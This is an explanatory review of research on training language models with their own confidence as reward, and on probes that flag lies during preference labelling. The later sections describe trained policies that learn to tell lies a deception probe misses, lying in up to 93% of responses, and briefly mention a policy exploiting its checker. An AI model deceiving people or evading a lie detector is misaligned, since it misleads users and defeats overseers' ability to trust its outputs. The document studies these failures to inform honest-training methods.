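Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran similar training for longer in *No Free Lunch*. The table gives MATH500 accuracy with self-certainty as the reward.

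| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Qwen2.5-3B improved for about 20 steps and then declined until it was worse than before training. Its instruction-tuned version declined from the start. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had already been trained on large amounts of maths and was still improving at step 80.

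Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.6% at step 60, while Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% at step 58 for the same model trained on the same problems. They lowered their learning rate during the run, which may have kept the model from reaching the decline.

The early improvement for Qwen2.5-3B came entirely from the answer format. MATH500 counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box, and the base model often didn't. Zhang and colleagues sorted nearly all of the 500 responses by whether the answer was correct and whether it was properly formatted.

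| | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The number of answers that counted rose by 28 in 20 steps, but the number of right answers fell by 2. By step 40 the model was solving 30 fewer problems than at the start. (The paper gives 235 right answers at step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

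Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to how much a model rechecks its work. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached its length limit. Training on certainty reduced words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" from 5.4% of the model's words to 3.4% by step 80. At first this helped the model finish, but later the model stopped catching mistakes. In one case, it added up the terms of a polynomial wrongly and boxed the result without checking.

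The evidence that this training helps base models but not instruction-tuned ones is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but both names normally refer to versions with further training, and the models' long rechecking in the examples is consistent with that. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 43.6% to 47.6% on maths. How much a model can gain probably depends on how often it loses right answers to bad formatting or endless checking, and instruction tuning usually fixes much of that already.

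### What majority voting converges to

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a theorem about where training on majority votes leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) Let $p_k$ be the probability, after $k$ updates, that a response ends in the majority answer. Those responses earn 1 and all others earn 0. If each update goes all the way to the optimal policy, with the current policy as the reference model, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$:

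$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes, which should hold with enough samples, and that every update makes this answer more likely. Under these assumptions, $p_k$ approaches 1, and the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update. The final policy gives only the initial majority answer and keeps the solutions that lead to it in their original proportions. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to rewards based on certainty.

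Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35%, and other answers the rest of the time.

| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer started only 5 percentage points behind, but each update multiplied the odds against it by 2.7. If the two probabilities had been swapped, the same procedure would have produced a model that is right 93% of the time.

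In real training, a gradient step covers only part of the distance to the optimum, so the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only to the idealised updates. The second assumption is then not enough to guarantee convergence, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The calculation also resets the reference model at every update. With a fixed reference model and $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 0.64. Fixing the reference model offers little protection in practice, though, because $\beta$ is often around 0.005, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

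The assumption of a stable majority is doubtful when the leading answers are almost equally common. With eight samples per question, the right answer in the example would win the first vote more than 40% of the time, assuming the other answers are too scattered to win. A few lucky votes could put it permanently ahead.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't predict that accuracy will fall. Suppose the model answers a second problem correctly 60% of the time, so its accuracy across both problems starts at 47.5%. If it converges to the majority answer on each, it will always get the second problem right and the first wrong, which raises its accuracy to 50%. For accuracy across many problems to fall much below its starting level, majority answers usually have to change from right to wrong, which the first assumption rules out.

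### How real runs collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. For a while, using the majority vote as the reward matched or beat training on true answers. Then the share of responses agreeing with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five different rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

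The rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because longer responses have lower probabilities.
- Rewarding low entropy (little spread in the next-token probabilities), averaged over the response, led to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it improves the average.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data.

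In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its most likely answer was correct. Of the other 3, 2 went from wrong to right and 1 from right to wrong. This is close to what the theorem predicts for a single problem.

Training on one problem can also change the answers to others. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to answer two other problems correctly. But these were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier single-problem runs, so they were probably easier to correct than most.

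How soon training collapses depends heavily on the model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did not collapse during the run. He et al. suggest using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains. Measuring the collapse step needed no labels and took less than a fifth of the computation of training on true answers.

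He and colleagues call collapse inevitable for rewards that come only from the model's own confidence. As an alternative, they had the model check its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy kept improving, although the policy seemed to exploit the checker for a while around step 200. They class this as an external reward because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But the judgment still comes from the model, as p(True) does, so the result suggests that some internal signals are less prone to collapse than others.

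### Why small sets of problems are safer

When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random subsets of the problems, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The model saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32 and about 38 times in the set of 512, so collapse doesn't come from repeating the same problem too often. Training on the smallest set also moved the policy only about half as far from the starting model as training on the set of 512 did.

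Training on a small set of problems was safe even when the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, all the majority answers used as labels were still wrong, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen. The model can't have learned this from the labels, but it may have learned to format and finish its answers, as Qwen2.5-3B did in *No Free Lunch*.

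The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Some changes to a network move all its answers in the same direction, for example toward a favourite number or a short reply. With $N$ problems, each one receives $1/N$ of the training signal, but a shared tendency receives some from every problem.

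Ding's model gives each problem two possible answers. If $z_i$ is the log odds of the first answer to problem $i$, and $p$ is its probability, then

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}, \qquad F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared tendency, and $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. This $F$ is for votes among three samples. The first term sharpens each problem toward its current majority answer, and does so more slowly when there are more problems. The second pushes all problems toward the same answer at a rate that does not depend on $N$. While the probabilities are between 21% and 79%, a small shared push makes itself larger. Outside that range it dies away. Adding problems keeps the model undecided for longer, which gives the shared push more time to grow.

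In simulations, collapse set in at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F_0)},$$

where $F_0$ is the value of $F$ at the model's initial confidence. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, this gives about 500 problems, close to the 536 that Ding measured. At 70% confidence it gives about 1,900, and above 79% no number of problems causes collapse. This fits the finding that some models last much longer than others, and it contradicts the idea that every model must eventually collapse.

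Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task was to determine whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. When the standard network collapsed, it gave every input the same answer, and this happened more often with more problems. A version that could not shift all its answers together never collapsed. When Ding added back a strong enough shared bias, nearly every run collapsed. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in this kind of network, but a language model has many more shared tendencies, and nobody has yet shown which ones drive its collapse.

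The theory is also poor at predicting individual cases. A simulation based on measurements of the untrained network correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding tried rewarding variety across problems, which kept the two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task.

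### A more selective certainty reward

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept self-certainty as the signal but changed how they turned it into a reward. They first reproduced the decline by training Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Average self-certainty rose from 55.03 at step 30 to 61.54 at step 80, while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Certainty also became more uneven within each response, so the average could be high even when the model was unsure about some tokens.

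Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), sorts the tokens of a response from most to least certain and averages self-certainty in ten windows spread over that ranking. A response beats another to the same question if its self-certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens, and skips a question if all the remaining responses earn the same reward. The table gives average accuracy on 12 maths and science benchmarks. The Intuitor and true-answer figures come from the checkpoint that did best in validation, while the SIF figures come from the end of training.

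| Model | Start | Intuitor | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Comparing many windows seems to matter. When Lu and colleagues simply gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses in each group, Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 75.9% in validation but finished at 6.1%. When they used Intuitor's reward and dropped 40% of responses at random, it finished at 15.1%. SIF also beat training on true answers on both Qwen models. Since SIF uses less information about which answers are right, some of its advantage probably comes from how it filters updates, which could also help training on true answers.

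The SIF results do not yet show that certainty can be a safe reward in long runs. SIF's runs lasted 115 steps, while the most stable runs by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 before collapsing. In one run, SIF's accuracy on its training problems fell from 75.2% in the middle to 71.1% at the end, a much smaller drop than Intuitor's, which was from 68.6% to 24.6%. Lu and colleagues say that any guarantee of stability would need a separate analysis.

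They proved that rewarding average self-certainty can make accuracy rise and then fall even in a very simple model. The model chooses between a common wrong answer (80%), the right answer (19%) and a rare wrong answer (1%). It is least certain after the common wrong answer and most certain after the rare one. Training first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the right one, which reaches 51.5%. Probability then shifts to the rare wrong answer, which ends up with nearly all of it. So a certainty reward can lead a model to an answer it almost never gave at the start, whereas in the theorem about majority votes, training always ends at the initial majority answer.

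### Self-confirmation rather than deception

Certainty training can go wrong even when a model isn't deceptive and states what it represents as true. Majority voting treats the model's most frequent answer as true, so each update makes the model more likely to give that answer and more confident in it. If the answer is wrong, like Gemma's "BMW", asking the model again or reading its token probabilities will only seem to confirm it.

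Training raises the model's confidence to fit its answers, so the result can look like honest reporting. In the worked example, the model starts out nearly undecided between two answers, and an honest report would include that uncertainty. After three updates the uncertainty is gone, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

None of these experiments used a probe to check whether a collapsed model's activations still favour the right answer, so some models may be stating answers that they represent as false. But the reward does not encourage concealment, because it depends on certainty whether or not the answer is true. Very short replies, repetition and the same answer to every question are also easy to notice, so they would be poor ways to deceive.

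Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether the model's own errors cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. In a second set of runs, they used the true answers to remove every question the majority got wrong. Accuracy stayed stable in the second set. In the first, the majority answers became less and less accurate before accuracy dropped sharply, as would be expected from self-confirmation.

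Replacing some of the votes with true answers can break the cycle. With true answers for 20% of questions, Wang and colleagues' method came much closer to the results of training on true answers alone. The method predicts which votes are likely to be wrong, uses true answers where a correction would change the update most, and drops the other doubtful questions. The choice of questions mattered, since in an earlier comparison with a limited number of corrections, choosing the questions to correct at random still led to collapse.

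## Lie detectors in preference labelling: the first experiments

People who rate a model's answers can't always tell when an answer is false, so preference training can reward convincing lies. A probe could alert raters to lies they would otherwise miss, but a model trained on the resulting labels might learn to tell only the lies that the probe misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which happens. The trained models became mostly honest under some conditions and lied in more than 85% of responses under others. The outcome depended on how many lies the probe caught, on the training algorithm, and on how close training kept the policy to the reference model.

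### How SOLiD works

The procedure is called SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It assumes two kinds of labeller. Costly labellers, such as experts with time to check the facts, recognise lies and prefer the truth. Cheap labellers don't recognise lies and tend to prefer them. SOLiD uses the costly labellers only where a probe suspects a lie:

1. Costly labellers mark a small part of the data, 5% in these experiments, as truthful or deceptive.
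2. A probe learns to tell the two apart from the activations in the middle layer of the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the end of each response.
3. The probe scores the rest of the data. Costly labellers review the responses it flags, and cheap labellers judge the others.
4. Their judgements determine which response in each pair is preferred.
5. The starting model learns to imitate the preferred responses, which gives the reference model. DPO then trains on the pairs directly, or a reward model learns from them and GRPO trains the policy on its scores.

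The probe's signal is frozen and used only for labelling. During GRPO, the policy's reward comes from the reward model, so the policy can learn about the probe's blind spots only insofar as the reward model has learned them from the labels. Methods that reward a policy directly with a probe's score lack this separation.

A developer could run SOLiD unintentionally. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving raters a "deception alarm" is equivalent, because the same people act as cheap labellers when the alarm is silent and as costly ones when it goes off.

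In the experiments, a formula stood in for both kinds of labeller. It gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1, and a detected lie −1. A truthful response kept its reward of 1 even if the probe wrongly flagged it, because a costly reviewer would clear it. The rewards set the chance that the lie in a pair became the preferred response:

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

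This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The paper's text puts the second figure at 5%, but that would require a reward of about −2. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), gives 12% for the same rewards.

### What counts as a lie

For these experiments, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each conversation, a prompt gives an AI system several facts and a user asks a question. Each also includes two responses to the question, one truthful and one deceptive. They used 58,500 conversations for preference training, 3,250 for the probe and 3,250 for the final tests.

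In one conversation, the AI system is an app that recommends entertainment and reports to company executives. Its prompt mentions rising usage, good reviews, a planned feature and a marketing campaign. The prompt also includes a log entry about a faulty filter that led the app to recommend unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer has heard rumours and asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and its cause, while the deceptive one denies any incident and mentions the rise in usage.

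Cundy and Gleave define a deceptive response as one that the earlier conversation directly contradicts. They don't have to decide what the model believes, because the relevant facts are in its prompt. The definition also excludes false claims about the wider world, such as Gemma's answer about the Volvo bus.

The data are slightly broader than the definition. The instructions for writing DolusChat called for four types of lie: fabrication, exaggeration, minimization and omission. In one sample conversation from those instructions, a commander who has missed a compulsory safety course asks whether there is anything important to know before a briefing. The deceptive response mentions only bus maintenance and happy passengers. It misleads the commander, but nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

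### When lying pays

Suppose a policy lies without regard to the probe, and the probe catches each lie with probability $t$. The average reward for a lie is then

$$t \times (-1) + (1-t) \times 2 = 2 - 3t.$$

Telling the truth earns 1, and lying earns less than that on average when $t$, the fraction of lies the probe catches, is above 1/3. At $t = 0.7$, a lie earns −0.1 on average. The simulated labels have a similar threshold, 0.38. Averaged over caught and uncaught lies, the lie is the preferred response with probability $0.73 - 0.61t$, which is below one half when $t$ is above that threshold.

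This makes SOLiD look attractive, because a mediocre probe seems to be enough. It can also save money when lies are rare. Suppose a developer has 120,000 responses and one in ten is a lie. Costly labellers would have to check about 3,000 responses to find 300 lies. In Cundy and Gleave's example, a probe trained on about that many catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful responses. Reviewing everything it flags takes another 15,000 labels, for a total of 18,000, and lying then earns −0.4 on average. If the developer spent the same 18,000 labels on randomly chosen responses, reviewers would check only 15% of the lies. Lying would then earn 1.55, which is more than the truth earns. (The paper gives 1.475, but its own formula gives 1.55.)

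The saving disappears in DolusChat, where half the responses are lies. With a probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses, SOLiD would need 54,600 costly labels for 120,000 responses. Checking that many responses at random would cover 45% of the lies, enough to remove the incentive to lie without any probe. Cundy and Gleave study SOLiD because they expect developers to adopt something like it to cut costs, and they don't present it as the best available method. They also tried a cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, which rejects flagged responses without a review.

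The calculation fails if the policy can choose which lies to tell. A policy that tells only undetected lies earns a reward of 2 each time, more than any honest policy can earn. SOLiD therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie, and it depends on training not leading the policy to the lies the detector misses.

### How many lies the trained models told

The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on DolusChat. It caught about 68% of lies when the cut-off was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful responses, and about 91% when it was set to wrongly flag 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful responses. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They picked 1,598 features whose descriptions related to deception, but that detector's AUROC was only 0.903.

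The researchers kept the same probe but changed its cut-off, so that it caught a different share of lies in each labelling run. With GRPO, the results switched abruptly. The trained policies were mostly honest when the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, but lied on the overwhelming majority of questions when it caught fewer than about 70%. The paper puts the switch at about 70% or 75% in its main text and at about 60% in an appendix, so the exact point is uncertain, and it would probably differ on other data.

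Lying could do better than honesty only if the probe caught fewer than a third of a policy's lies. The probe caught about 70% of the lies in the dataset, so a policy that lied at random would have done worse than an honest one. Yet the GRPO policies lied most of the time, so they must have been telling lies that the probe tends to miss. Cundy and Gleave confirmed this by scoring the policies' responses at the cut-off they had used for labelling. The responses passed with very high probability, so the lies count as undetected deception in the sense used here.

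With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as the probe caught fewer lies, but stayed below 25% at the detection rates the paper treats as realistic. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training | Lies caught in labelling | Deceptive responses after training | Probe scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Very similar to those of truthful responses in the dataset |
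| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the cut-off, but many well above those of truthful responses |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly higher than those of truthful responses |

Before any of this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave deceptive responses to about 22% of the prompts, so both of the more honest policies in the table lied less than the original model. Cundy and Gleave found the original model's rate surprising and checked the responses by hand. Typically, either the prompt said that someone had compromised the assistant and was forcing it to lie, or the lie was harmless.

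GPT-4o decided which responses were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave labelled 100 of the responses themselves and agreed with it on 91. On review, they found that 3 of the 9 disagreements were their own mistakes, so the judge may be somewhat more accurate than 91%. An error rate of 6 to 9% can't explain the difference between 8% and 93%, but it makes small differences between mostly honest policies hard to interpret.

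The judge also had only two labels, and one example in its instructions labels a polite refusal to discuss a product's problems as truthful. Some of the fall in deception could therefore come from models withholding information rather than telling the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues later added an "ambiguous" label for cases such as refusals and revised the instructions. The new judge consistently found more deception than the old one in responses from Llama-3.1-8B policies, though the effect of the detection rate looked much the same.

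### Could the probe still catch the deceptive policy?

The probe's scores could still help identify some lies by the GRPO policy that lied 93% of the time. The policy's responses scored just low enough to pass, but many scored far above typical true statements. A lower cut-off would catch many of these lies but also cause more false alarms. Policies trained with laxer cut-offs were also more likely to tell lies that a stricter fixed cut-off could catch, presumably because their training had not penalized those lies.

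The DPO policy's scores were also high, but 85% of its responses were truthful, so lowering the cut-off would wrongly flag many truthful ones. The two policies with raised scores lied at very different rates, so a high average score after training doesn't by itself show that a policy is deceptive.

Cundy and Gleave tested what the probe responds to by scoring different answers to one test-set question. Changing a few words to make a false answer true lowered the score from almost 1 to almost 0. False answers in Russian, in verse and in casual English all scored above 0.999. So the probe seems to respond largely to meaning, even in styles absent from its training data. But one false answer they wrote by hand to test its limits scored only 0.07, and some false answers from a GRPO policy scored even lower. The probe's score therefore depends partly on wording, which a policy can learn to change.

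### Why a KL penalty can protect honesty

The KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy towards lies the probe misses. An undetected lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth, so by the earlier formula for the optimal policy, its odds relative to the truth grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. A detected lie gets a reward 2 lower than the truth, so its odds shrink by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$.

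Suppose a reference model tells the truth 90% of the time, tells lies that the probe would catch 8% of the time, and tells lies that it would miss 2% of the time. These figures are invented. The optimal policies are then:

| β | Truthful | Detected lies | Undetected lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| 0.25 | 45.2% | about 0% | 54.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | about 0% | 99.8% |

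Undetected lies get the highest reward in every row, but a strong penalty keeps them uncommon because they were rare in the reference model. With a weak penalty, that initial rarity has little effect. This idealised calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the rewards of 2, 1 and −1 exactly and that training reaches the optimum, so its values of β are not predictions for real runs.

The pattern was the same when the probe caught about 70% of lies. With β below 0.05, about 90% of the GRPO policy's responses were undetected lies. As β rose, the deception rate fell towards zero. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the KL penalty, which developers usually add to prevent degenerate text, helped keep the models honest.

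Changing β had much less effect when the probe caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the labelled data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what set them apart. The incentive calculation supports this. If the reward model can't tell detected lies from undetected ones, it gives all lies the same average reward, 2 − 2.7 = −0.7. The truth has a higher reward, so training doesn't push the policy towards lying even when the penalty is weak.

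Weakly constrained policies also wrote strangely. At β = 0.001, their replies all followed one template, with only a few details changed to suit the question. Anyone who read a batch of them would probably notice. Replies at the default β of 0.1 were much more varied and fluent, so the deceptive policies trained at that setting are more worrying.

A strong penalty can preserve only the honesty that the reference model already has. In a later statistical analysis, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two predictors of how much undetected deception the final policy would show: the rate of undetected deception in the reference model, and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to honest responses. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they could not tell which had the larger effect. The analysis is correlational, but it fits the idea that the penalty keeps a policy's behaviour close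 to its reference model's, whether that behaviour is honest or deceptive.

### Does DPO stay honest because it explores less?

Cundy and Gleave attribute DPO's lower deception rate to limited exploration. Under GRPO, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt and each one is scored, so it can learn which kinds of lie the reward model scores highly. DPO trains on only one pair of pre-written responses per prompt, which makes it hard to learn why some lies are preferred and others rejected. Both methods used the same labelled pairs, so differences in the data can't explain the result. In theory, DPO and GRPO also have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how training searches for it and how close it gets.

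The explanation is plausible, but several of the paper's own results complicate it.

Before DPO or GRPO, the model was trained to imitate the preferred responses. At a detection rate of 70%, about 30% of these were lies, so a model that imitated them faithfully would have lied about as often. But the resulting reference models, from which DPO started, rarely lied, and their deception rate changed little with the detection rate. Cundy and Gleave suggest that one pass through noisy data was too little to learn the pattern. Models trained with DPO may have stayed honest partly for a similar reason, because the training was too weak to change an honest model very much.

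They also compare DPO with a policy that lies exactly as often as the preferred responses do, and find that DPO comes much closer to this than GRPO. Their comparison uses the mistaken 5% figure for detected lies. With 12%, lies make up about 23% of the preferred responses when the probe catches 82% of them, while the DPO policy lied 15% of the time. The DPO loss also does not reward matching that share. Lies lose in 77% of pairs, so if the model could not tell which lies the probe would catch, the optimum at β = 0.1 would reduce the odds of lying by a factor of tens of thousands. A rate of 15% therefore suggests either that training stopped well short of the optimum or that the model had learned something about which lies escape detection.

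The DPO policies stayed below 10% deception even at very low values of β, which Cundy and Gleave take as further evidence of a basic difference between off-policy and on-policy training. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe caught about 90% of lies in those runs, and β made little difference to GRPO at that detection rate either. The informative comparison would be at a detection rate of about 70%, where GRPO depended strongly on β.

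In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave kept GRPO's exploration but trained a second reward model on the actual rewards of 2, 1 and −1 instead of noisy preferences, so that it could learn directly which lies the probe had missed. With this reward model, GRPO policies became honest only when the probe caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. So the policies' honesty also depends on how much information about the probe the training signal contains. DPO has no separate reward model to extract that information from the whole dataset and apply it to new responses.

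Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone can explain the abrupt switch, because the policy's deception rate rose so much. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. However, the KL-regularised optimum can change just as sharply. In the invented example with β = 0.1, undetected lies make up 14% of the optimal policy's responses if the reward model scores them 0.2 higher than the truth, and 90% if it scores them 0.6 higher. A moderately better reward model could therefore be enough to cause the switch.

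The two training set-ups differed in other ways too. The GRPO reward included a small bonus for less predictable text, which encourages exploration. The DPO loss had an extra term that trains the model to imitate preferred responses, which discourages exploration. A cleaner test would train DPO on fresh pairs written by the current policy and ranked by the GRPO reward model. If deception then rose to GRPO's level, exploration would be the likely cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not use DPO in their follow-up, so their results don't settle the question.

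### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in labelling only if it catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant kind of data. They also advise training with an off-policy method, strongly penalizing departures from a trusted, honest reference model, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

The advice about detection rates has the best support, since GRPO policies in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were mostly honest when the detection rate was above 90%. Off-policy training generally produces worse models than on-policy training, and it is unclear why it appears safe. A strong KL penalty may also be impractical, as Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of its coefficient, β.

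All the training runs used DolusChat, and the probe was trained on the same kind of conversations it later helped label. On unfamiliar text, a probe would probably catch fewer lies or raise more false alarms. The starting models had also already been trained to be fairly honest, so the results might differ for a model without that training.

The simulated labellers' preferences depended only on whether a response was a lie and whether the probe had detected it. Real raters also judge whether an answer is useful, and that judgement is the main reason to employ cheap labellers. If only truth mattered, a developer could train on the small set of costly labels alone. DolusChat has no measure of usefulness, so the experiments can't show whether SOLiD keeps a model helpful while making it honest.

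Hollinsworth and colleagues point out two more simplifications. Every pair contained one truthful and one deceptive response, whereas real preference data would include many pairs in which both responses are truthful or both are deceptive. Each response also went to a labeller separately, although real raters usually compare the two side by side. A rater who sees a flagged lie next to a truthful answer might judge both differently.

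In a summary of the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the DolusChat setting "somewhat contrived" because the conversation always contains the facts needed to spot the lie. A monitor that reads the text can easily spot it, and they expect such a monitor to outperform a probe. Probes would be more useful where the text gives no sign of the lie, a case these experiments did not test.

The three model sizes that Cundy and Gleave trained showed no clear trend, so it was also unclear what would happen with larger models. Probes became slightly more accurate with size, with the AUROC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion, which should let developers catch more lies for the same number of false alarms. But a larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn which lies the probe misses, and a 90% detection rate might then be too low.

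## Lie detectors in preference labelling: larger models and changed data

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD, which sends flagged responses to costly labellers, on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Larger models allow more accurate probes, which should make SOLiD more effective, but larger reward models and policies may also be better at exploiting the cheap labellers' errors.

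They kept DolusChat, the simulated labellers and the rewards, but adjusted the KL penalty coefficient β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. This was because models of different sizes drift different distances from their reference models when β is fixed. They also replaced GRPO with CISPO, a close variant, and did not use DPO.

Deception now rose more gradually as the probe caught fewer lies than it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where it switched abruptly. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the main causes were the new KL control and the reward model's shorter training run (two passes through the data instead of four). Undetected deception was nearly the same when they repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β, which suggests that the change to the reward model's training mattered more.

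### How firm the trend is

The main measure is undetected deception, the share of responses that are deceptive and that the probe scores below 0.999. This cut-off stays the same in every test, regardless of the cut-off used for labelling. When the labelling probe caught 99% of lies, undetected deception was 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

For Llama, a test for a steady decline across model sizes was significant at all five detection rates, from 60% to 99%. At 80% and above, the decline was clear even without the largest model (p ≤ 0.003). At lower rates it was only marginally significant (p = 0.041) and depended on the largest model, which was trained only once per setting. For Qwen, the decline was clear at 90% and 99% (p < 0.001) but not significant at 70% or below. So the evidence for a decline is good only at detection rates where SOLiD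 already worked fairly well on small models.

Larger reward models were better at scoring undetected lies above honest responses when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, which partly justified the worry about reward models. The trend did not appear at higher detection rates, presumably because the data contained too few undetected lies to learn from. Policies also told more undetected lies when their reward models favoured them more strongly, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen.

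Larger models probably did better overall because they were more honest to begin with. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive responses to around 80% of the prompts and the largest to fewer than 20%, partly because small models invent details that aren't in the prompt. The KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference model, so undetected deception might have fallen with size even if the probes had not improved. SOLiD still seems to have helped, since at detection rates of 90% and above the larger policies told fewer undetected lies than their reference models did. Training each size on the cheap labellers' judgements alone would show how much of the decline comes from the detector.

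### What the remaining 14% means

The prompts were written to give the AI system something to hide, so the 14% rate does not estimate how often the model would lie in ordinary use. The rate comes from 200 prompts and a single training run, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 19%. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with a human on 43 of 50 responses from the dataset, so the 14% may include some honest responses and leave out some lies.

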